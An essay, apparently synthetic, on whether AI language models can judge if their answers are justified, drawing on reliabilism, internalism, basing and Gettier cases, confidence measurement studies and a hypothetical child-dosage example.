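# Does an AI system know whether its outputs are justified?

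## What it means for an answer to be justified

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Systems built on such models now answer questions in medicine, law, mathematics and programming, and most tests of these systems count how many answers are right. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, distinguish the truth of a conclusion from its justification, meaning whatever makes it well supported. A conclusion can have either without the other. We can therefore ask whether an output is right, whether it is well supported, and whether the system that produced it can tell that it is well supported.

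A conclusion is justified in this sense if there are adequate grounds for it, meaning evidence or argument that supports it, even if no one has defended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of the belief that five plus five equals ten, which most people have never tried to justify and would struggle to if asked. Their belief still has good support.

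### One dose, four answers

Suppose a nurse asks an AI system what single dose of a drug to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The correct dose is 15 mg per kg of body weight, so the right answer is 300 mg. The hospital's formulary lists approved drugs and their doses, and the system may or may not have the relevant page.

| Case | How the system reaches its answer | Answer | Right? | Well supported? |
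|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound page | It has the formulary page, which lists 15 mg per kg, and multiplies by 20 | 300 mg | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky number | It has no information on this drug and outputs a figure common in text about doses | 300 mg | Yes | No |
| Misprint | It has the page of a normally accurate formulary, which a printing error has changed to 10 mg per kg, and multiplies by 20 | 200 mg | No | Yes |
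| Stray number | It has no information on this drug and outputs another common figure | 500 mg | No | No |

In the misprint case, the answer is justified even though it is wrong and could harm the child. Nothing available to the system counted against the page, and a careful pharmacist with the same page and no other information would have reached the same figure. Most epistemologists accept that a justified belief can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had excellent reasons to believe Newton's physics, though Einstein later showed that they were mistaken.

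Estimating whether an answer is correct is therefore a different task from assessing whether it is justified. A perfect detector of wrong answers would accept both answers of 300 mg and reject the other two. A perfect assessor of justification would accept the answers based on the sound page and the misprint but reject the lucky number, so it would disagree with the detector on two of the four answers in the table.

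In practice, estimating whether an answer is correct overlaps with judging whether it is supported. A system whose only source is a page that misprints a dose as 200 mg can do no better than give that answer a high chance of being right. If misprints are rare, such estimates will match how often the answers are right over many questions. An estimate of correctness is then a fair substitute for a judgement of support, unless it comes from something other than the grounds for the answer, such as a learned pattern that questions about common drugs usually get right answers. Scoring a model's confidence against an answer key cannot by itself distinguish these cases, so it provides only indirect evidence about justification.

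The table has no column for whether the system can tell that its answer is well supported, because the system could judge that support well or badly for any of the four answers. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who correctly answers in a history quiz that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he also gets most of the other questions right, which suggests that he learned the dates and never forgot them. Philosophers still disagree about whether he knows the date. Either way, he is a poor judge of how good his answer is, and a model that answers well while reporting low confidence would resemble him.

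### Having grounds and using them

Now suppose the sound page is in the system's input but does not affect the answer. The system outputs 300 mg because that figure is common, and would have done so without the page. The answer is right and good grounds for it are available, but it is not based on them.

Epistemologists say that a person has "propositional justification" for a conclusion when they have good enough grounds for it, whether or not they draw it. A belief has "doxastic justification" when the person actually holds it on the strength of such grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and comes to believe that it is dangerous when a black cat crosses the street. She has propositional justification for her belief but not doxastic justification, because she bases it on superstition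 instead of the evidence.

Ingrid lacks basing, which means believing something because of one's grounds rather than merely having both the belief and the grounds. Most accounts of basing are causal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, but a belief isn't based on everything that causes it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, drops a cup of tea in surprise, scalds a leg and comes to believe that it hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but is no evidence for it. Kevin McCain tries to exclude such cases by counting only direct causes. Roughly, a reason is a direct cause of a belief if intervening to change the reason would change the belief while every other relevant cause stays the same.

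Keith Lehrer doubted that a reason must cause a belief for the belief to be based on it. He imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a card reading, then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The lawyer sees that the argument works, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to sustain the belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that it seems wrong to call the belief justified if the cards alone sustain it. Goldman's reply seems stronger for a user deciding whether to trust the next answer from the same source.

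McCain's account also suggests testing the dosage system by changing the page to 10 mg per kg, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the answer falls to 200 mg. If it stays at 300 mg, the answer did not depend on what the page listed. If it falls, the page influenced the answer, but as in the case of Sylvia and the teacup, it could have done so without supporting it.

### Must the grounds be available to the believer?

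Internalists hold that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer through reflection or introspection. Some internalists require only that it be part of the believer's mental life, whether or not the believer can access it. Externalists hold that facts the believer can't access can help justify a belief. According to reliabilism, the leading externalist theory, whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it.

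The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes the best-known case against externalism, which comes from Laurence BonJour. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that he has this power or that such a power is possible. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was plainly unjustified because, from Norman's own standpoint, nothing supports it. Externalists have answered with cases that support their view. In one from Amia Srinivasan, a young woman of Arab descent leaves a dinner convinced that her polite host is racist. She cannot name anything he did, but he is racist, and she has picked up subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan thinks the woman's belief is justified and amounts to knowledge.

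A system that gets 99 doses in 100 right, but could cite nothing in support of any of them, is in much the same position as Norman. A reliabilist can call its answers justified, but an internalist cannot. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models come close to reliabilist justification but lack reflective justification for the information they pass on.

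Internalists also disagree about how much must be available. Some require access only to the grounds, while others, including Roderick Chisholm, require access to whether the grounds are adequate. This stronger requirement involves second-order judgement. "The dose is 300 mg" is a first-order judgement about a drug, while "This page is good support for 300 mg" is a second-order judgement about the answer and its grounds. Whether an AI system can tell that its outputs are justified is a question about second-order judgement, and it stays open whichever theory of first-order justification is right. A reliable system may be unable to find out that it is reliable, and a system with the right page in its input may still be unable to tell a page that establishes the dose from one that mentions the drug in passing.

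A justified true belief may not be knowledge. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge. The dosage system could also be right by luck. If the formulary has the misprint of 10 mg per kg and the ward has recorded the child's weight as 30 kg instead of 20, the system will answer 300 mg, which is correct only because the two errors cancel. Even excellent judgement about the support for that answer would not have revealed the errors. Philosophers have proposed further conditions to exclude this kind of luck, such as modal safety (the requirement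 that the belief could not easily have been false), but no resulting definition of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

This vocabulary comes from the study of people, and whether a language model has beliefs is disputed. *The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the dispute by assessing outputs, so a system that gives a delivery date without access to tracking data has made an unjustified assertion, whatever its internal states. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) count a model as believing a statement when it assigns the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. Their candidates for justification include a written chain of reasoning, citations, a trace back to the training data, and a probability from a model whose probabilities match how often it is right. They leave open which of these is valid.

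### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software selects one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities through many layers of simple units. In the basic design that Hila describes, each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies another function to the sum. Training sets the weights. The values that the layers compute for a given input are the model's internal activations, or hidden states.

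Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so the chain of thought can change the answer, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

Developers usually train a model in stages. They first train it to predict the next token in ordinary text. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) attributes some unsupported answers to this stage, because a plausible reply in an authoritative tone is statistically more likely than "I don't know". Developers then collect human ratings of the model's answers and adjust the weights to make the kinds of answers people rate highly more probable. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that a computer has verified against an answer key or a set of tests.

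Rewards based on raters' preferences or on checks of the final answer need not depend on the grounds for that answer. A rater may prefer a confident answer to a well-supported one, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that training on a learned model of such ratings may reinforce overconfidence. A check on the final answer alone would reward a lucky guess as much as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning, and it would penalise sound reasoning if the final answer was miswritten.

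### Four places to read confidence

Confidence is a system's estimate that its answer is right, and researchers read it in four places.

- **Stated confidence.** A prompt asks the model for a number or a phrase such as "fairly confident".
- **Token probabilities.** Researchers combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses their geometric mean, $\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\right)$, where $m$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ the probability of token $i$ given the question and the tokens before it.
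- **Repeated sampling.** The model answers the same question several times, and the share of the most common answer serves as the confidence. Seven answers of 300 mg in ten runs give 0.7.
- **Internal activations.** Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the hidden states whether the answer will be right.

Lin and colleagues explain that stated confidence and repeated sampling require only the model's text. Using token probabilities requires an interface that exposes them, and probes require access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for many commercial systems.

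Different measures of a model's confidence can diverge widely. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, repeated sampling and probes in five small Qwen2.5 models. The probes predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, not whether they were right. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the other two signals, where 1 would mean the same ordering of questions and 0 no relation. It was also unstable across response formats, as confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 correlated at 0.126 with confidence in five verbal labels. Of 15,000 replies on the numerical scale, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The models could then pass on questions, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering gains points on average whenever the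 chance of being right is above two thirds, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where their stated confidence was 90 or more. Larger models may well be more consistent, but a claim about "the model's confidence" still means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

All four readings concern whether the answer is right. In the misprint case, all four could be high with good reason. A high reading for the lucky number would be a mistake, but checking the number against an answer key could not reveal it.

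### Four views

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether present systems can judge how well their own conclusions are supported, and about whether they need to. Some hold that the answers of a sufficiently accurate system are justified whether or not the system can tell. Others hold that language models have no justification to know about, because they generate plausible text and do not hold conclusions for reasons. Many experimental researchers hold that models can at least partly judge their own answers, and cite confidence measurements that separate right answers from wrong ones. A fourth group places justification outside the system, in a proof, a test or a source that someone else can check.

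## The view that reliable performance is enough

Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" proposed process reliabilism, the best-known version of reliabilism. On this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, several epistemologists later saw the paper as a turning point in their field.

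Goldman explained the value of reliability with an espresso machine, in a passage quoted at length in *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018). A good cup of espresso tastes the same whether or not the machine is reliable, but a reliable machine will probably make another good cup tomorrow if you still have it. Similarly, a correct answer of 300 mg is equally good for the child in front of the nurse whether it is lucky or well-founded, but a well-founded answer gives the nurse more reason to expect a correct one for the next child.

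Goldman did not require perfect reliability, and he left the required level vague. He treated inference separately, because even a good inference can lead to false conclusions when its premises are false. For an inferred conclusion to be justified, the premises must be justified and the inference must be "conditionally reliable", meaning that it mostly gives true conclusions when its premises are true. In the misprint case, consulting a normally accurate formulary is reliable and multiplying by the child's weight is conditionally reliable, so the answer of 200 mg is justified even though it is wrong. The lucky number is unjustified if repeating a common figure is an unreliable way to find a dose.

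This view extends easily from people to machines, so that if a system's way of answering gives mostly true outputs, those outputs are justified. The condition doesn't require the system to be able to tell anything about itself, so it need not know that it is reliable or that its answers are justified. Goldman held the same view about people, and left open whether someone with a justified belief knows that it is justified.

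Reliabilism is attractive for several reasons. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, credits it with explaining how justification is connected to truth. It also allows small children to have justified beliefs about the toys in front of them, even if they could not defend them. And it avoids a regress. If a belief were justified only when the believer had a justified belief that its source was reliable, that second belief would need a third, and so on without end.

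### Trusting what no one can inspect

Scientists who use computer simulations already rely on processes that they cannot follow step by step. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who does not know every part of it that affects whether its result is well supported. Some simulations have too many steps for anyone to check them all. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing their results.

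Durán and Formanek answer with what they call computational reliabilism, the view that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence of reliability. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly solves the intended equations and comparing its results with real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers look for results that quite different models share. The third is the record of similar techniques, including their failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

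Their example of robustness comes from two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One modeled individual people and their contacts, and the other modeled local populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5–10% more of the population infected. Because the models were built so differently, their agreement is evidence that the timing does not depend on one model's simplifications. Agreement between two language models would usually be weaker evidence, since models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes.

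Computational reliabilism requires more than Goldman's theory, in which a reliable process justifies a belief whether or not anyone has shown that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this doesn't explain why scientists verify and validate their programs. In their view, a researcher can rely on a simulation without following its steps, but a researcher who calls a verification procedure reliable must be able to give reasons. Those reasons may rest on further methods that also need support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of support ends.

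In this theory, the researcher holds the belief, and the simulation does not have to assess anything. The theory is therefore a good model of how a hospital might come to trust a dosage system. But the hospital's staff then have to make the second-order judgement, so the theory does not show that anyone can do without it.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He groups the indicators of reliability into three types: the technical performance of the algorithm, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes through which a research community accepts or rejects it. He argues mainly against the view that we can justify an algorithm's output only by showing how its inner workings produced it.

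Durán also warns against treating a high score as sufficient. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.954, which means it had about a 95% chance of giving a randomly chosen criminal's photo a higher score for criminality than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. Durán mistakenly describes this as classifying about 95% of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Critics soon suggested that the difference might have been facial expression, because the non-criminals in the examples that Wu and Zhang published seemed to be smiling slightly.

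Durán concludes that Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing, based on someone's face, that they were a criminal, however accurate the network was. This fits awkwardly with his own definition of a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. A network that sorted most faces correctly wherever people used it would meet that definition. He could reply that reliability is a tendency to get things right over a suitable range of cases, and that success on one collection of photos is poor evidence of such a tendency. That reply seems right to me about the photos, but it shows only that Wu and Zhang lacked evidence that the network was reliable.

 

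His definition also requires that people specified, coded and maintained the algorithm with the help of reliability indicators. On that stricter reading, the outputs of two identical programs could differ in justification if careful engineers wrote one program and the other came about by accident. A plain reliabilist would say that the outputs of both are equally justified, and that we only have better evidence about the first.

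### Reliable transmission and reflective knowledge

Hila accepts that language models come close to reliabilist justification, but thinks only internalist justification produces knowledge. On his account, a model reliably passes on information whose basis people have already worked out. Someone with reflective knowledge understands why a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently evaluates how reliable its source is. He thinks people have a duty to do this in their areas of competence. He worries that people who accept reliable answers without understanding them will end up with less well-justified beliefs, even if more of those beliefs are true.

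This describes the dosage system well when it looks up a figure that pharmacologists have established. It fits less well when a model answers a question that nobody has worked out before, because there is no earlier basis to pass on. A model might also evaluate sources well or badly, so whether models lack this part of reflective justification is partly an empirical question. Duncan Pritchard's objection is more fundamental, since he denies that reliability is enough for knowledge.

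Whether a reliable model knows anything depends heavily on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions to language models and surveyed about 100 philosophers and computer scientists on which they preferred and whether models can really know things. The simplest definition counts a true belief as knowledge if the believer also accepts what follows from it, and a second adds justification. A third, from Timothy Williamson, treats knowledge as a basic state that we cannot break down into belief plus other conditions. The fourth ties knowledge to intellectual virtue, and the fifth ties it to successful prediction.

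None of the five definitions is process reliabilism, so the survey does not measure support for Goldman's theory. But two people who use different definitions could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it knows something. For example, a model that answers accurately but cannot cite support for its answers might meet the definition based on prediction and fail the one based on virtue.

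### The clairvoyant and the man with the implant

BonJour's reliable clairvoyant, Norman, is the last of four characters who correctly believe through clairvoyance that the President is in New York. The other three have evidence against their beliefs. Samantha has seen news reports and apparently live television pictures that place the President in Washington, which are part of an official hoax to foil an assassin. Casper has often tried to check his clairvoyant beliefs, and each time they have seemed false. Maud's friends and relatives have given her a great deal of scientific evidence that clairvoyance is impossible.

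Goldman's original paper already included a proviso that a reliably formed belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. Samantha, Casper and Maud could each have taken account of the contrary evidence they had, so their beliefs are not justified. Norman has no evidence for or against his power, so the proviso does not apply to him and BonJour's objection stands.

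Keith Lehrer's case replaces the mysterious power with a device. A surgeon implants an accurate thermometer in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp, along with a computer that makes him think of the temperature the thermometer records. Truetemp doesn't know about the implant. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts these thoughts without reflection and never checks them against a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer held that Truetemp plainly does not know this, because he has no idea why his thought should be correct.

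Goldman gave one of several reliabilist replies in 1986, arguing that Norman does have a reason to doubt himself. If he had a power like clairvoyance, he would probably have come across some sign of it, so the lack of any sign should lead him to give up the belief. This reply preserves the verdict that Norman is unjustified, but it expects him to think about whether his own source is reliable, which is close to what internalists wanted.

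Goldman later suggested that people react to Norman as they do because they have a rough mental list of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and clairvoyance resembles the bad ones. Jack Lyons instead restricts the theory so that a belief can be justified without supporting evidence only if it comes from a cognitive system that developed through learning and innate constraints. This rules out beliefs from a newly implanted device. A language model might meet the condition, since its abilities come from training, but it is unclear whether training counts as learning in Lyons's sense.

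A reliabilist can also accept that Norman and Truetemp are justified, and argue that our intuitions to the contrary are poor evidence because we know that clairvoyance doesn't work and find the implant bizarre. Some experimental evidence supports distrusting these intuitions. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were more willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature just after reading a clear case of someone who lacked knowledge, and less willing after a clear case of knowledge.

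The two cases are also persuasive partly because Norman and Truetemp could have checked their beliefs. Truetemp, for example, could have bought a thermometer. It would be odd to call a model careless for not checking its answers when it has no way to do so, so the intuition may not apply to a model that can only answer. It applies better to a system that can search for sources but doesn't.

The surgeon has tested the device and knows that it is accurate, so she has good grounds for believing that it is 104 degrees when Truetemp says so, whether or not he is justified in believing it. A hospital that has tested its dosage system on many drugs likewise has good grounds for trusting it, even if the clairvoyant and Truetemp examples refute process reliabilism as a theory of the system's own justification.

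### Which success rate counts?

The surgeon's kind of justification still requires a figure for how reliable the system is, which raises what philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism. A particular process of forming a belief happens only once, so it has a success rate only as an instance of a type of process that happens many times. Every process belongs to many types, and these have different success rates.

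Suppose the hospital tests its system on 10,000 questions, with the invented results below. The nurse then asks for a child's dose of a rarely used drug, so the answer belongs to all three classes.

| Class of question | Questions | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Drug dosages | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Children's doses of rarely used drugs | 40 | 22 | 55% |

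The answer looks justified if the relevant figure is 95%, but unjustified if it is 55%, which is little better than a coin toss. Even if the system had got all 40 questions in the smallest class wrong, its overall score would still have been 94.8%.

The narrowest class can't always be the one that counts, because we can keep narrowing until the class contains only this question, asked on this occasion. Its success rate is then 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong, so every true answer is justified and every false one unjustified. We would then have to give up the verdicts on the lucky number and the misprint, which depend on a difference between truth and justification.

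One proposal is to stop dividing a class when further divisions no longer change the success rate. In the example, that would rule out the 95% and 80% rates, but it wouldn't settle on 55%, because some rare drugs are probably easier than others. Another proposal, which Goldman favoured in the 1980s, is to choose the narrowest type of process that helped cause the belief. By that standard, the table sorts answers wrongly because it groups them by topic, and a system could use the same process for two topics or different processes for two questions on the same topic.

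This matters for a language model because, in one sense, every answer comes from the same process of running the network on some text, and that process is right 95% of the time. Described that way, the lucky number is as well justified as the answer worked out from the formulary. To separate them, we have to say that the model repeated a common number to get the lucky answer, but copied and multiplied a figure to get the other. Psychologists have at least rough categories for how people form beliefs, such as seeing, remembering and guessing. Applying such categories to a network requires evidence about what happened inside it, and a count of right answers does not provide that.

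Some philosophers say that the right type depends on the purposes of whoever is asking. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system for general use could reasonably look at the overall figure, while the nurse should look at the figure for children's doses. This is sensible practical advice, but as a theory of justification it has the odd result that the same answer can be justified for the buyer and unjustified for the nurse, even though the system produced it in the same way.

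The nurse also faces a statistical problem. If the 40 questions are a random sample of their kind, the standard error of the 55% figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{40}} \approx 0.079,$$

so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 40% and 70%. The same calculation for all drug dosages gives a range of roughly 76% to 84%. Narrower classes are more relevant to the question at hand, but they usually contain fewer cases to learn from. Unlike the generality problem, this one would become easier with more testing. No amount of testing will tell us which of several accurately measured rates makes an answer justified.

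A success rate also does not distinguish small mistakes from serious ones. Two systems that recommend the right drug dose 80% of the time are equally reliable on Goldman's account, even if one's mistakes are off by a few milligrams and the other's by a factor of ten. A reliabilist can reply that which risks to accept is a separate question from whether an answer is justified, but a hospital has to settle both questions before it uses the system.

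### What self-assessment adds

On the reliabilist view, a system doesn't need to judge its own answers for them to be justified, but doing so can make it more reliable. Suppose the dosage system withholds the 100 answers it is least confident in, and 70 of these are wrong. Of the 400 answers it still gives, 370 are right, which raises its success rate from 80% to 92.5%. Answering only when confident is then more reliable than always answering, and on Goldman's theory this would be true even if the system had no idea that its confidence was related to its accuracy. Whether the system could discover this from its own outputs is a separate question.

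Self-assessment can also take justification away. Goldman's proviso about available processes was meant for people like Samantha, who ignore evidence they could have used. If a model doesn't use a reliable signal that its answer is probably wrong, and using it would have led the model to withhold the answer, the proviso seems to make the answer unjustified. The proviso would not have this effect for a simpler model with the same success rate but no such signal. So a reliabilist can say that justification doesn't require self-assessment, but cannot always ignore self-assessment in a system that has it.

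## The view that language models have no justification to know about

If a language model's answers have no justification, there is none for the model to know about. Three arguments point towards the view that they have none. The first is that a model doesn't believe its answers, so it holds no conclusion that could be justified. The second is that its answers come from a process that is indifferent to truth. The third is that, although the answers are usually right, they could too easily have been wrong for anyone to gain knowledge by trusting them. People often conflate these arguments, but their premises differ, so it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

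### Understanding and belief

The argument from belief starts from doxastic justification, which requires a person to base a belief on good grounds. Believing a claim means holding it true, which requires understanding it. If language models don't understand what they output, they have no beliefs about it, so there is no belief to justify.

*Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard 2026) defends most of these steps, although its subject is trust. Pritchard argues that an informant deserves our trust as a person only if they tell us what they believe. He borrows an example from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she teaches, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out she believed none of it. In his view, a language model isn't even in her position, because it can neither believe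 nor disbelieve its outputs.

His main reason is that models learn to imitate human thought from huge amounts of human text, and imitating thought is not the same as thinking. He also argues that systems that describe images never see what is in a picture, because a change to the pixels that no person would notice can turn an accurate description into a wildly inaccurate one. This shows that the systems respond to features of images that people don't use. It is weaker evidence that they understand nothing, since people misjudge the lengths of lines in visual illusions and can still see.

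In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages and claim that language models differ from people at every one.

| Stage | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make sense of a whole situation | Split text into tokens |
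| Experience | Draw on remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Cannot monitor uncertainty and must always produce an output |
| Value | Make judgements that reflect their values and have consequences for them | Predict tokens with nothing at stake |

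Some proponents of this view conclude that language models have no way of forming, holding or revising beliefs. A user therefore receives a fluent answer although nobody has weighed the evidence for it, which they call "Epistemia". They say this condition persists even when the answers are accurate, so a high test score would not change their minds.

Some of these differences would not matter to justification even if they were real. Someone who has only read about hospitals can still have good grounds for stating a dose they find in a drug formulary, and having something at stake doesn't make the formulary better evidence. The claims about causality and metacognition matter more, because a system that couldn't reason or notice uncertainty would have trouble assessing whether its outputs are supported. But these are claims about what models can do, so experiments can provide evidence against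 them.

Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the evidence on reasoning is mixed. Models increasingly solve competition mathematics problems that require valid proofs, yet the same models can fail on altered versions of simple trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to work out the values of variables in short programs. It learned a general procedure for following a chain of assignments, whichever variables and values the program used. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such networks can't do anything like reasoning, though it doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text reason in the same way.

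Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models have no metacognition, and that "I'm not sure" is just more text with no internal signal of confidence behind it. They are right that a model has to output something, but the output can be a refusal to answer. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested declined to answer some questions when they had the option. We need experiments on confidence and abstention to find out whether models decline the right questions, because we can't determine this from the architecture alone.

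### What a description of the mechanism leaves out

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue from how models generate text, which they describe as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry the probability of each next token. On this view, true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution, and an answer is grounded only when the probabilities happen to match the facts or something outside the model constrains them.

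This description is accurate, but it leaves out how the network computes the probabilities. Suppose a network worked out that 300 mg was the correct dose and therefore made "300" the most probable next token. Its answer would still be drawn from that distribution, but the match between the probabilities and the facts would not be an accident. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. They point out that this inference mistakes the goal of training for a full account of what the trained system does, and ignores the later stages of training, which have other goals.

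We don't usually expect a justification to describe the mechanism that produced an answer. A pharmacist explaining why a dose is 300 mg will cite the formulary and the child's weight, and she doesn't need to describe her neurons. Similarly, if a model's answer depends on the formulary page in the right way, the answer still has that support even though matrix multiplication produced it. It would lack that support if the page made no difference to it, but that objection is about whether the answer is based on the page, and it needs evidence about the particular answer.

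### Do models have something like beliefs?

A direct reply to the argument from belief is that models do understand, at least in some domains. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) develops this reply against John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and answers as well as a native speaker. Searle concluded that neither the man nor the whole system understands Chinese.

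Choi asks what the rulebook would have to contain. It must handle arithmetic questions about numbers of any size, and no finite book could list all the answers, so it must contain a general method. Choi measures this kind of generality with

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)},$$

where $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs that a system $S$ can produce and $C(S)$ is the length of a complete description of the system. For a table of single-digit multiplication with 100 entries of about 7 bits each, Choi gets $\log_2 100 / 700 \approx 0.01$. A table for larger numbers needs more entries, so its score falls. A multiplication algorithm stays the same length however large the numbers become, so its score grows without limit. Choi says that such a system knows its domain, while the table has only memorised it.

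This is a useful answer to someone who thinks models only repeat stored text. But by this definition, a few lines of code for multiplication would count as knowing how to multiply, although they presumably don't believe anything. Someone who thinks knowledge requires belief can therefore accept all of Choi's mathematics and still deny that models know anything.

Others argue that models do have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives what it calls the easiest argument for this: models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A sceptic will reject the first premise.

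Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the claim that ChatGPT answers questions, which is harder to deny. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their view that it is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, we are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and we say literally that ChatGPT has done so. Answering makes sense as an action only for something with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that ChatGPT answers also justifies us in saying that it has beliefs.

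Pritchard would say that this mistakes an illusion for evidence. He invokes the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot, in which humanlike output leads people to attribute thought to a program. People also say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, but few would conclude that it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever could reply that ChatGPT's behaviour is far richer than a thermostat's. But the two sides disagree about whether ordinary descriptions of chatbots are evidence at all, so further impressive conversations are unlikely to settle the matter.

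A behavioural definition of belief is easier to test. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in saying that a model can count as believing something if it consistently outputs it, or something similar, when directly asked. The study measured whether models' answers were accurate and logically coherent. Larger Claude models did somewhat better, although an early version, Claude 1.2, broke the trend and did best. However, a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt, and Millière and Buckner note that this casts doubt on whether there is a stable belief behind them.

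Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model instead. They argue that training a model for something other than truth does not mean it cannot track truth. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but we still track the truth in some domains, because doing so is often useful. Predicting text might likewise be easier for a network that represents which sentences are true.

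They therefore suggest looking for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in producing its output. They set four requirements, which a state can meet to varying degrees. Suppose a researcher finds a state in the dosage system that seems to mark "The dose is 300 mg" as true.

- **Accuracy.** States of this kind should usually mark true sentences as true and false ones as false.
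- **Coherence.** If the system marks this sentence as true, it should mark "The dose is not 300 mg" as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for other subjects, such as capital cities.
- **Use.** The system should rely on the state, so that changing it changes the answer.

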